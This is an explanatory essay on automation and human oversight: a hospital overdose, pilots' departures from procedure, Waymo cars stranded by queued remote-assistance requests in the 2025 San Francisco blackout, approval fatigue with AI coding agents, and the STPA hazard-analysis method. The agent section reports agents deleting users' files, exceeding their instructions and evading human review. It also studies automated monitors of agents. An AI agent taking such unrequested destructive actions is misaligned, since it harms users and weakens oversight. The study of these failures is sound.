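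Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward that night, was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that Levitt thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, but saw that she was busy. The scan then confirmed the dose, and Levitt wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The boy swallowed all the tablets and later had a major seizure, but recovered.

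*The downsides of automating health care* (KevinMD, 2015) reports that the hospital, in its analysis, blamed an overly complex ordering program, a busy satellite pharmacy, alert fatigue, the nurse's unfamiliarity with the ward, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. These causes are all plausible, but a limit on the number of tablets in one dose would have stopped the order regardless. A wrong unit is one of the most predictable prescribing mistakes, so the lack of a limit was a fault in the order screen's rules, although the rules of the robot and the scanner were sound.

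None of this shows that paper was safer. PSNet notes that electronic ordering has markedly reduced prescribing errors, partly by eliminating illegible handwriting, and Wachter said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care in New Book* (2015) that "we are far safer with computers than without them". But with a paper order, someone would have had to count out the 38½ tablets by hand and might have questioned the dose.

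### Compliance or adaptation

These cases support different views of what makes work safe. One view is that procedures are the most carefully thought-out way to do a job, so accidents happen when people depart from them, and the remedy is to make people comply. The other, which Dekker favours, is that a procedure is one resource among several, and safety depends on people who can judge when it suits the situation.

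The traditional evidence that people should follow procedures comes from accidents. Dekker cites a 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified deviations from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. But Berman saw at least one deviation on every flight he observed, so finding one before a crash is weak evidence that it caused the crash.

Observations of normal flights are better evidence, and they support compliance more than Dekker's argument suggests. Dismukes and Berman traced the results of 518 departures from procedure on 31 of the flights. They found that 460 had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, but 44 put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or a wrong setting, that the crew had to correct. All 44 were clearly errors rather than skilful adjustments.

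Airlines require a crew to break off a landing approach if the aircraft is not stable, with the right speed, path and settings, by a certain height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet. Nine of the observed flights were still unstable at that height, and only one crew broke off. The other eight continued and stabilised the aircraft lower down, including one that stabilised at only 200 feet and landed long. Each crew could regard continuing as good judgement because it worked. But after so many safe landings, pilots learn to treat the limit as flexible. The Asiana crew at San Francisco also continued below 500 feet when they should have broken off.

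Sociologists call this gradual change *normalisation of deviance*. Dekker attributes it partly to rules written for the worst case, which seem excessive on an ordinary day. Each small departure that succeeds then becomes the starting point for the next.

The evidence for adaptation is strongest where procedures can't cover the work. When air traffic controllers or customs officers "work to rule" as a protest, following every regulation exactly, work comes to a halt. Aircraft mechanics often lack the right tools, the right parts or enough time, and keep unofficial notes on how to manage. Dekker also points to US aircraft carriers, which had a remarkable safety record in the 1980s although their crews had written down little of how they worked. These examples show that people can work safely without following detailed procedures, but not that better procedures would have made them less safe.

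Adding too many rules can lead people to stop keeping up with them. *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* reports an airline executive's account of senior captains who had stopped updating their manuals because new procedures kept arriving, often to close a gap from the latest minor incident. The book adds that they all retired alive. That is weak evidence that the updates were useless, since nearly all airline captains retire alive, but procedures can't help people who don't read them.

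Many writers now want to combine approaches to safety. In a paper on patient safety, NHS England (2015) recommends keeping existing methods for investigating failures and also studying how everyday work goes right. *Approaches to Safety* distinguishes ultra-adaptive, high-reliability and ultra-safe ways of managing risk, and holds that each improves in its own way. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle what a person should do when a particular procedure looks wrong.

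Whether someone should depart from a written procedure depends largely on whether other people are relying on them to follow it. TCAS can separate two aircraft only if both crews do as it orders, so a crew that improvises can defeat the other's correct response. Compliance therefore matters a great deal, even if a crew sometimes has a better idea. By contrast, nobody's safety depended on the boy in San Francisco taking his antibiotic that minute, and the nurse could have held back the tablets and telephoned a pharmacist at almost no risk. A procedure can allow for such cases by naming the steps at which anyone may stop and ask.

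## When automation must wait for a human decision

Stopping to ask is riskier for a car at a busy junction than it would have been for the nurse in San Francisco. It is also less useful if the person answering has already had a hundred similar questions that day.

Designers often make a machine ask for confirmation when it is uncertain or the action could be dangerous. The request can itself cause a failure if the answer comes too late, as when slow answers stranded Waymo's robotaxis during a power cut in 2025. It can also cause a failure if the person approves it without reading it properly, as users of AI agents often do.

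### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, it said, they also send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer.

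The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. The two filings together give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
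| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stationary Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
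| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. The count includes stops caused by traffic or other drivers as well as stops at dark signals.

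According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made roughly three-quarters of the crossings without a long stop. The rule for dark signals therefore seems to have worked in most cases.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said that the surge in requests that held up the cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

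These figures measure the harm only roughly. City staff reported only some of the incidents because they had more urgent work, and the agency admits that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge in requests, so it may have stopped for another reason.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". He was right about the rule for dark signals, but less so about the rule to wait for confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. But by December 2025 it had hundreds of cars in one earthquake-prone city. It also had some warning from another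 emergency that June, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response. The waiting rule was at fault because a designer with good reason to expect a large outage should limit how long a waiting car can block a junction.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. With fewer requests, a person is less likely to check the decision of a car that misjudges a junction. But the person can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

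### How a queue forms

A hypothetical example shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind. Suppose 800 cars share 70 staff, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car drives for 12 minutes between requests, it sends one every 13 minutes, and the staff receive 800 / 13 ≈ 62 requests a minute. They can answer 70 a minute, so they keep up.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail and each car drives for only 4 minutes between requests. If nobody had to wait, the cars would send 800 / 5 = 160 requests a minute, but the staff can still answer only 70. Once the queue settles:

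1. Seventy cars a minute get an answer and drive on. Each drives for 4 minutes, so 70 × 4 = 280 cars are driving at any moment.
2. Another 70 cars are being served.
3. The remaining 800 − 280 − 70 = 450 cars are waiting.
4. The queue moves at 70 cars a minute, so each car waits 450 / 70 ≈ 6.4 minutes.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Cars driving | Cars being served | Cars waiting | Average wait |
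|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 738 | 62 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10 | 700 | 70 | 30 | 0.4 minutes |
| 8 | 560 | 70 | 170 | 2.4 minutes |
| 4 | 280 | 70 | 450 | 6.4 minutes |
| 2 | 140 | 70 | 590 | 8.4 minutes |

The queue forms when cars drive for less than about 10.4 minutes between requests. Below that, each minute less of driving adds a minute of waiting. If cars drove for 4 minutes between requests, the company would need 160 staff to keep up, or its 70 staff would have to answer each request in about 23 seconds.

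Staffing based on averages works on ordinary days because cars usually need help independently of one another. Suppose each of the 800 cars needs help once every two hours of driving. The staff then receive about 6.6 requests a minute on average, and more than 15 cars need help at the same moment only about 0.1% of the time. With 15 people on staff, cars would almost never have to wait.

A blackout gives all the cars the same difficulty at once. If each car goes from one request every two hours to one every 4 minutes, demand rises 30-fold, and a staffing margin meant for chance variation is far too small. A larger fleet can make this worse. Its independent requests vary less relative to their average, so the company can manage with fewer staff per car on ordinary days, but it then has less spare capacity per car when they all need help.

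Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They included a team that deals with collisions and emergency services. If the number was similar that evening in December, fewer than 70 people would have been free to answer requests from San Francisco.

The other inputs are unknown. Senator Markey's office asked seven driverless car companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation. The calculation therefore shows how such a queue behaves but can't reconstruct the one in San Francisco.

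Waymo's cars have obstructed the city's streets in large numbers since then. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Each event affected many cars at once, but that alone doesn't show that the cars were waiting for remote staff.

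### AI agents that ask for approval

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on a user's computer. Many agents work freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and need the user's approval to do anything outside it. Others ask for approval for nearly every command or change.

The user is then in the position of Waymo's remote staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took inside the company. Of these, 720 went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user. OpenAI had a second AI agent review them instead, and it refused seven.

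A user would need two hours to read the 720 requests at ten seconds each, and one who agreed with the reviewer would find about 99 in 100 of them acceptable. If the user has gone home, the agent stops at the first request and waits until morning. Unlike Waymo's staff, the user can clear the queue at once by approving everything, so too many requests may lead to a missed danger rather than a delay.

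Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a user may reject a harmless plan just because they prefer another approach. Planting a danger and seeing whether people notice it, as in the simulator experiments, is a better test.

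Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
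| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats human attention as a limited budget. A reviewer who gets five requests can read them all, but by the three-hundredth request is likely to approve a malicious one. Asking for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe.

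But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have cared less than usual because the code was not theirs, or not understood the commands. Anthropic was also testing a product that it sells, and the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic conceded that someone who reads every request carefully might be worse off relying on the check.

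Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

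### What experience changes

People let an agent act without approval more often as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Users' own accounts are similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading requests defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

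The survey's 48% is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who rejected a dangerous command. The two groups did different work, and people may overstate how careful they are. They may also read a request without understanding what it will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in working products show a bare command on a single line, with little explanation of its effect.

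Public reports suggest that both problems matter. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had switched off approval requests, and in 31 the request did not give enough information. Some reports involved both problems.

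In one incident, a user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" also stands for that directory. To catch the mistake, a person checking the command would have had to notice that single character.

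The reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely publish accounts of bad commands they rejected. Zhong and colleagues found errors by the model in 168 reports and weaknesses in the software that runs its commands in 218. Human review was not the most common factor, and asking users for approval more often would not have fixed the model's errors or the software's weaknesses.

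### Approving each step or watching the work

A person can also let the agent work, watch what it does and interrupt when something looks wrong. Experienced users seem to do this more often. Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 52% that they checked the result afterwards.

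| | Approving each step | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person can act | Before each action | While the agent works | After it has finished |
| What it demands | A decision for every request | Attention throughout the task | One longer review |
| When it fails | The person is absent or stops reading | The harm happens before the person notices | The harm cannot be undone |

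Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the work. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how much harm the interruptions prevent. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who approves each step can also correct the agent when it asks for approval, without interrupting it.

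People watching an agent that usually works well tend to become complacent. Several agents working at once are also hard to follow, and one interviewed practitioner said it was impossible to see what they were doing.

Setting rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped fewer unauthorised actions than either alternative. The people who wrote them had set most to "ask", which returned the decision to them during the work, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

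The better method depends largely on whether an action can be undone. If an agent makes a mistake while editing a document, the user can interrupt it and restore the old version. Nobody can take back a leaked password, so a person has to stop that action beforehand. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, although it used a model to judge this and could not see the whole system around each action. If the estimate is roughly right, agents could ask users for approval far less often and still ask about the actions that matter most.

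Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it asks the user before the agent can access sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary approval requests but needed fewer decisions from the user. In eight of 11 other tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents found and reversed the damage. In the remaining three, the user could still reject the changes. The system protects files on the user's computer, but it can't take back a message the agent has already sent.

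Waymo's remote staff answer individual requests from cars rather than watching them continuously, according to the company's account of remote assistance. Confirming that one car may cross a junction doesn't show a staff member how many others are waiting. After the blackout, Waymo added an alert that tracks how many cars are waiting, so that managers can act before they fill the streets.

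## How common these failures are and how good the evidence is

A collection of accidents can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Waymo could count its stranded cars because each one logged its stops. Nobody logs the moments when a pilot is wrong about which mode the automation is in, so estimates depend on accident reports, pilots' own accounts and observers in the cockpit. Two large reviews for the FAA brought much of this evidence together.

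### What the two reviews found

The FAA formed a team after the crash at Nagoya, where the first officer and the autopilot had made opposing control inputs. The team's report was *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The team had too little time to conduct its own studies, so it relied on existing accident and incident reports, published research, and meetings with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. It heard concerns about mode awareness for every type of aircraft it examined, regardless of manufacturer.

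According to *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of accident analyses, the team also found incorrect settings in 28% of reports, improper use of systems in 15% and a lack of mode awareness in 6%. The last figure is probably too low, because "it is difficult to report what one is not aware of".

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) read the reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, and 734 voluntary reports from US pilots and air traffic staff. At least two people had to agree on which errors and other problems each report described. The group also obtained summary data on 9,155 ordinary flights during which trained observers sat in the cockpit and noted what the crew did.

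| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Errors in manual handling or flight control | Over 60% |
| Problems with crew coordination | Over 60% |
| Errors in cross-checking | Almost 60% |
| Reduced awareness of the situation | 58% |
| Unexpected or unexplained behaviour by the automation | 46% |
| Errors in mode selection | 27% |
| An aircraft malfunction | 15% |

Errors in using the flight management computer, most of them programming errors, appeared in 60% of the voluntary reports.

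The figure for mode selection is doubtful. It implies seven accidents, but only two with such errors appear in an appendix to the same report, which would be 8%. Even if seven is right, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 46%, assuming the 26 accidents were drawn at random from a larger set. They were not, because the group chose only accidents that involved managing the flight path and had a final report by July 2009. This excluded the crashes at Amsterdam and San Francisco and the loss of Air France 447.

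"Manual handling" covers wrong flap settings, mismanaged thrust and failing to take over after the autopilot disconnected, as well as clumsy flying. The 60% therefore does not measure how many crashes better hand-flying would have prevented.

The working group concluded that mode confusion had persisted despite the remedies that followed the 1996 review. Some manufacturers had changed their displays, and some airlines required pilots to call out every mode change. The observers' notes showed that crews could make all the required calls and checks and still become confused. Crews that avoided confusion had usually worked out beforehand what a mode would do next.

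The group gave four main reasons why pilots depart from procedures: the procedure may not suit the situation, the crew may have no time for it, it may be too detailed, or skipping it may appear to do no harm. The last reason is especially important for cross-checks, because the route data in a flight computer are nearly always correct and a pilot who checks them carefully almost never finds an error. Observers rated some crews as outstanding for little more than following the required procedures before take-off, which suggests that many crews did less.

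The 1996 team had already warned against drawing a simple lesson from such departures. A Boeing study had found that adherence to procedures by the pilot flying could have prevented more accidents than any other measure it examined. But the study did not cover why pilots had departed from procedures or how many accidents they had avoided by doing so.

### Why a share of accidents is not a rate

A share shows how often a factor appears among the accidents someone has collected. A rate shows how often something happens per flight. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

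| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10 million | 20 million |
| Accidents involving mode confusion | 6 | 8 |
| Other accidents | 24 | 12 |
| Share involving mode confusion | 20% | 40% |
| Mode confusion accidents per million flights | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All accidents per million flights | 3 | 1 |

The share of accidents involving mode confusion doubles, and their number rises from six to eight, yet a passenger in the later period is a third less likely to be in such an accident. The share has risen mainly because other accidents have become much rarer. Something similar has happened in aviation, where better terrain warnings have greatly reduced the risk of flying a working aircraft into the ground, which raises the share of every other kind of accident.

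The shares in the working group's table also add up to far more than 100%, because one accident can count under several headings. An accident in which the crew selects the wrong mode, fails to check it and then handles the recovery badly appears in three rows. Eliminating one of those errors might have prevented the accident or made no difference.

A factor can even be less common in accidents than on ordinary flights. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of the flights they watched, while malfunctions were present in 15% of the accidents and over half of the major incidents. The lower figure for accidents doesn't mean that malfunctions protect an aircraft, since most malfunctions are minor and the accidents were specially selected. The figure for major incidents is high because an unusual malfunction is often the reason agencies investigate an event that fell short of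 an accident.

#### Who reports and who investigates

Voluntary reports depend on what pilots notice and choose to write down. Nearly 60% of the reports the working group read involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route, which seemed surprisingly high. When the group plotted these reports by month, they peaked around the time that Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced new satellite-era departure routes, which the airports then withdrew to deal with the problem. The high percentage was therefore partly the result of a difficult change at two airports, not just of conditions across American aviation.

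Investigating agencies also differ in what they look for. Some examine an airline's culture or training in detail, and others hardly mention them. The working group coded what each report contained and did not reinvestigate the accidents. If a report doesn't mention a factor, the factor may have been absent, or the investigators may not have looked for it.

Lists of accidents depend just as much on who compiled them. Gawron lists 26 accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013, drawn from the 1996 review and a later FAA collection, and 24 of them happened before 1997. Between the 1996 review and mid-2009, Gawron lists two events, but the working group found 26 accidents. The drop in Gawron's list is therefore weak evidence that the problem had almost disappeared.

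#### Rescues that nobody counts

The working group found that pilots often prevent trouble but almost nobody records how they do it. Of its sources, only the cockpit observations deliberately included good performance. Reports on major incidents often describe a crew that saved the aircraft but concentrate on what went wrong.

One rescue that was recorded involved a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005. Its software accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the aircraft pitched out of control. The crew had no checklist for this, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites it as a case in which pilots had to rely on their own knowledge and skill. A smaller problem that a crew catches within seconds may never be recorded. Accident records therefore make pilots look worse than they are and understate how often the automation needed their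 help.

### What ordinary flights add

Observers on ordinary flights come closest to measuring a rate, because someone watches whether or not anything goes wrong. In take-off and climb, they rated the crew's handling of automation as poor or marginal on 9.65% of flights. The working group analysed the notes behind such ratings. The choice or use of modes contributed to 41.4% of them, and in 21.4% it was linked to an adverse consequence, such as confusion, extra work or a wrong speed or altitude. If those notes are typical:

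- 0.0965 × 0.414 ≈ 4% of flights had a problem with modes that contributed to a low rating.
- 0.0965 × 0.214 ≈ 2% had one with an adverse consequence.

Trouble with modes is fairly common but very rarely ends in an accident. In the mid-1990s the world's airliners made about 15 million departures a year, so 2% would be about 300,000 flights. The accident rate was two to three per million departures, or at most about 45 accidents a year from all causes. The figures come from different years, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

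The observations also had limits. Airlines supplied many of their own observers, and standards varied between them. Pilots may also behave more carefully when someone is watching. An observer can see that a crew has selected the wrong mode, but may not notice that a pilot who says nothing has misunderstood a correctly selected mode.

Comparing accidents with ordinary flights is more informative than looking at accidents alone. Cross-checking errors appeared in about 58% of the accidents, which was more than twice their share of observed flights. That share was therefore below 29%. If both groups were measured in the same way, the accident risk on flights with such an error, relative to flights without one, would be at least:

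(0.58 / 0.29) / (0.42 / 0.71) ≈ 3.4

This is a reason to take cross-checking seriously, but it doesn't prove that missed checks cause accidents. A rushed crew is more likely both to skip a check and to make other mistakes. Different people also measured the accidents and the flights, for different purposes. Investigators have months to search a cockpit recording for a missed check, while an observer has to notice it as it happens.

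### Whether small errors predict accidents

Accidents are too rare to show whether most safety measures work. At 2.5 accidents per million departures, 15 million departures a year would produce about 37 accidents. A training course that prevented one in ten would reduce the total to about 34, but chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about six in either direction. The FAA team made the same argument but did not include this calculation. It recommended that the industry also track incidents, common errors and difficulties in training, on the grounds that most accidents have precursors.

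The working group's data complicate that advice, because the group found no simple relation between how often a type of error appears in incidents and how often it appears in accidents. Safety is often pictured as an iceberg, with a few accidents above the water and many similar incidents below. The group thought this might hold for accidents as a whole, but not for each kind. Air traffic controllers can see on radar that an aircraft has turned the wrong way, so lateral errors are common in reports and usually harmless. A wrong flap setting has fewer safeguards against it and can be fatal the first time it happens.

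Counting incidents is still useful if the records also show what stopped each one. A fall in reported errors may mean that crews make fewer errors or that they notice fewer. Of the automation errors recorded by cockpit observers, crews detected and dealt with 52% before they led to another error or put the aircraft into an undesired state. A fall in that percentage would be a warning even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

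### What laboratory failures leave out

Experiments avoid many of these problems. Researchers can compare people working with and without automation, and they count successes as carefully as misses. Experiments are therefore the best evidence that automation can cause people to overlook a failure.

The students missed 41% of the events their aid did not announce, but such events were bound to occur in the experimental task. Estimating how often a miss causes harm in real work would require multiplying three probabilities: that the automation fails in this way, that the person misses it, and that nothing else catches it. Experiments mainly measure the second, which may change when failures are very rare.

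Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving studies and found that the experiments also use a narrow range of failures. Drivers who respond well to a loud request to take over may still not notice the car drifting slowly out of its lane without a warning. An average over many studies of one kind of failure can therefore be precise but wrong for another kind.

The timing of the failures is also artificial. Shayne Loft has pointed out that failures placed at random give participants little chance to learn when to watch more closely, as a pilot might after a late runway change.

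Neither experiments nor flight records have properly answered some practical questions. In 1980 Wiener and Curry asked how quickly manual skills deteriorate. More than thirty years later, almost every group of airline or manufacturer staff that the working group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in these skills. Few could offer direct evidence, because airlines did not usually collect it. The simulator test described earlier provides some, but its 16 pilots are a small sample for drawing conclusions about a whole profession.

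### Execution failures and rule faults in the record

None of these reviews sorted accidents by whether the rule was sound. The working group's categories describe what the pilots did, how the automation behaved and what the training lacked. Asiana 214 would count as an error in using the automation, and a reader couldn't tell from that category that the rule for HOLD was also faulty. One category is called "failures unanticipated by designers", but the group used it for any failure without a checklist or procedure, which may well include some that designers had foreseen.

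Investigators identified a malfunction in only 15% of the 26 accidents, so broken equipment cannot explain most of them. The remaining explanations are sound rules applied in the wrong conditions, faulty rules and human error, often in combination. In 23% of the accidents, the automation used a different control strategy than a pilot would, which can surprise a crew even when the strategy is good.

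Telling the two kinds of failure apart would require evidence about what the designers knew. In the Amsterdam accident, the Dutch investigators found that Boeing's safety board had discussed the same false readings five years earlier. Without that finding, the accident would look more like a chance altimeter fault. Such evidence is usually in a manufacturer's files, which many investigations never examine. The 1996 team urged investigators to look for the causes of each human error, including the design. In 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group still had trouble finding any investigation that looked in depth at errors made by people other than pilots and controllers.

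## What reduces these failures

Engineers can look for design mistakes before anyone uses a system. Designers can make automation easier to follow and redirect, airlines can train pilots for moments when it misleads them, and regulators can require some of this work.

### Hazard analysis

Older methods of hazard analysis can miss accidents in which every part works, because they mostly start from parts that break or readings that drift out of range. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *HAZOP*, which is common in chemical plants, they ask what would happen if a quantity such as flow or pressure departed from its intended value.

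Leveson's alternative, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the controller can be a program or a person. Either one chooses actions using a model of the process, which feedback keeps up to date. If the model is wrong, a sound rule can produce a harmful action. The autothrottle at Amsterdam was using a false height, and the pilot at San Francisco had a false belief about the autothrottle, so STPA can describe both accidents as a controller acting on a wrong model.

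The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, which records who or what can give each command and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gives four ways a command can be unsafe. The example of automatic train doors in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* can illustrate all four.

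| How the command is unsafe | The command "open the doors" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | There is a fire on a train at a platform, and the doors stay shut |
| The controller gives it when it is harmful | The doors open between stations at full speed |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doors open just before the train stops |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller stops holding the doors open while passengers are still getting off |

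To find the harmful cases systematically, the analysts consider every combination of the facts that matter. Suppose these facts are whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. The combinations give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts, four of which are in the first row below.

| Train | Position | Emergency | If the doors open | If the doors stay shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
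| Moving | Anywhere | Yes or no | Harmful | Correct until the train stops |
| Stopped | At a platform | No | Correct | Passengers are delayed |
| Stopped | At a platform | Yes | Correct | Harmful |
| Stopped | Away from a platform | No | Harmful | Correct |
| Stopped | Away from a platform | Yes | Possibly harmful | Possibly harmful |

The last row is the most useful result, because neither action is always safe. A designer who thought only of ordinary journeys would write "open if the train has stopped at a platform", which would trap passengers if a fire stopped the train in a tunnel. The analysis doesn't provide a rule for this case, but it requires the designer to choose one.

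In the fourth step, the analysts might ask why the doors would open on a moving train. One possibility is that the controller measures speed from the wheels, and the wheels have locked and are sliding on wet rails. The sensor is working correctly when it shows that they aren't turning, so someone looking only for broken parts could miss the problem. The designer could require a second speed measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels.

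#### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios the older methods did and many more, at a much lower cost. The published evidence is more modest. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in three methods and split them into three groups. Each group used each method once, on train doors, anti-lock brakes or the collision avoidance system TCAS, and listed safety requirements for the software.

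| Average | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time needed | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so these beginners produced more requirements per hour with STPA. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, which means either that no two methods produced the same requirement, which is unlikely, or that the researchers counted duplicates separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether STPA found everything the other methods did. It also rests on only nine group lists, and a long list may still leave out the most dangerous case.

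Leveson concedes that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist, and considers a 2022 study of a fertilizer plant by Jamal and colleagues the best of them. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire later analysed the same design and identified the problem, with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

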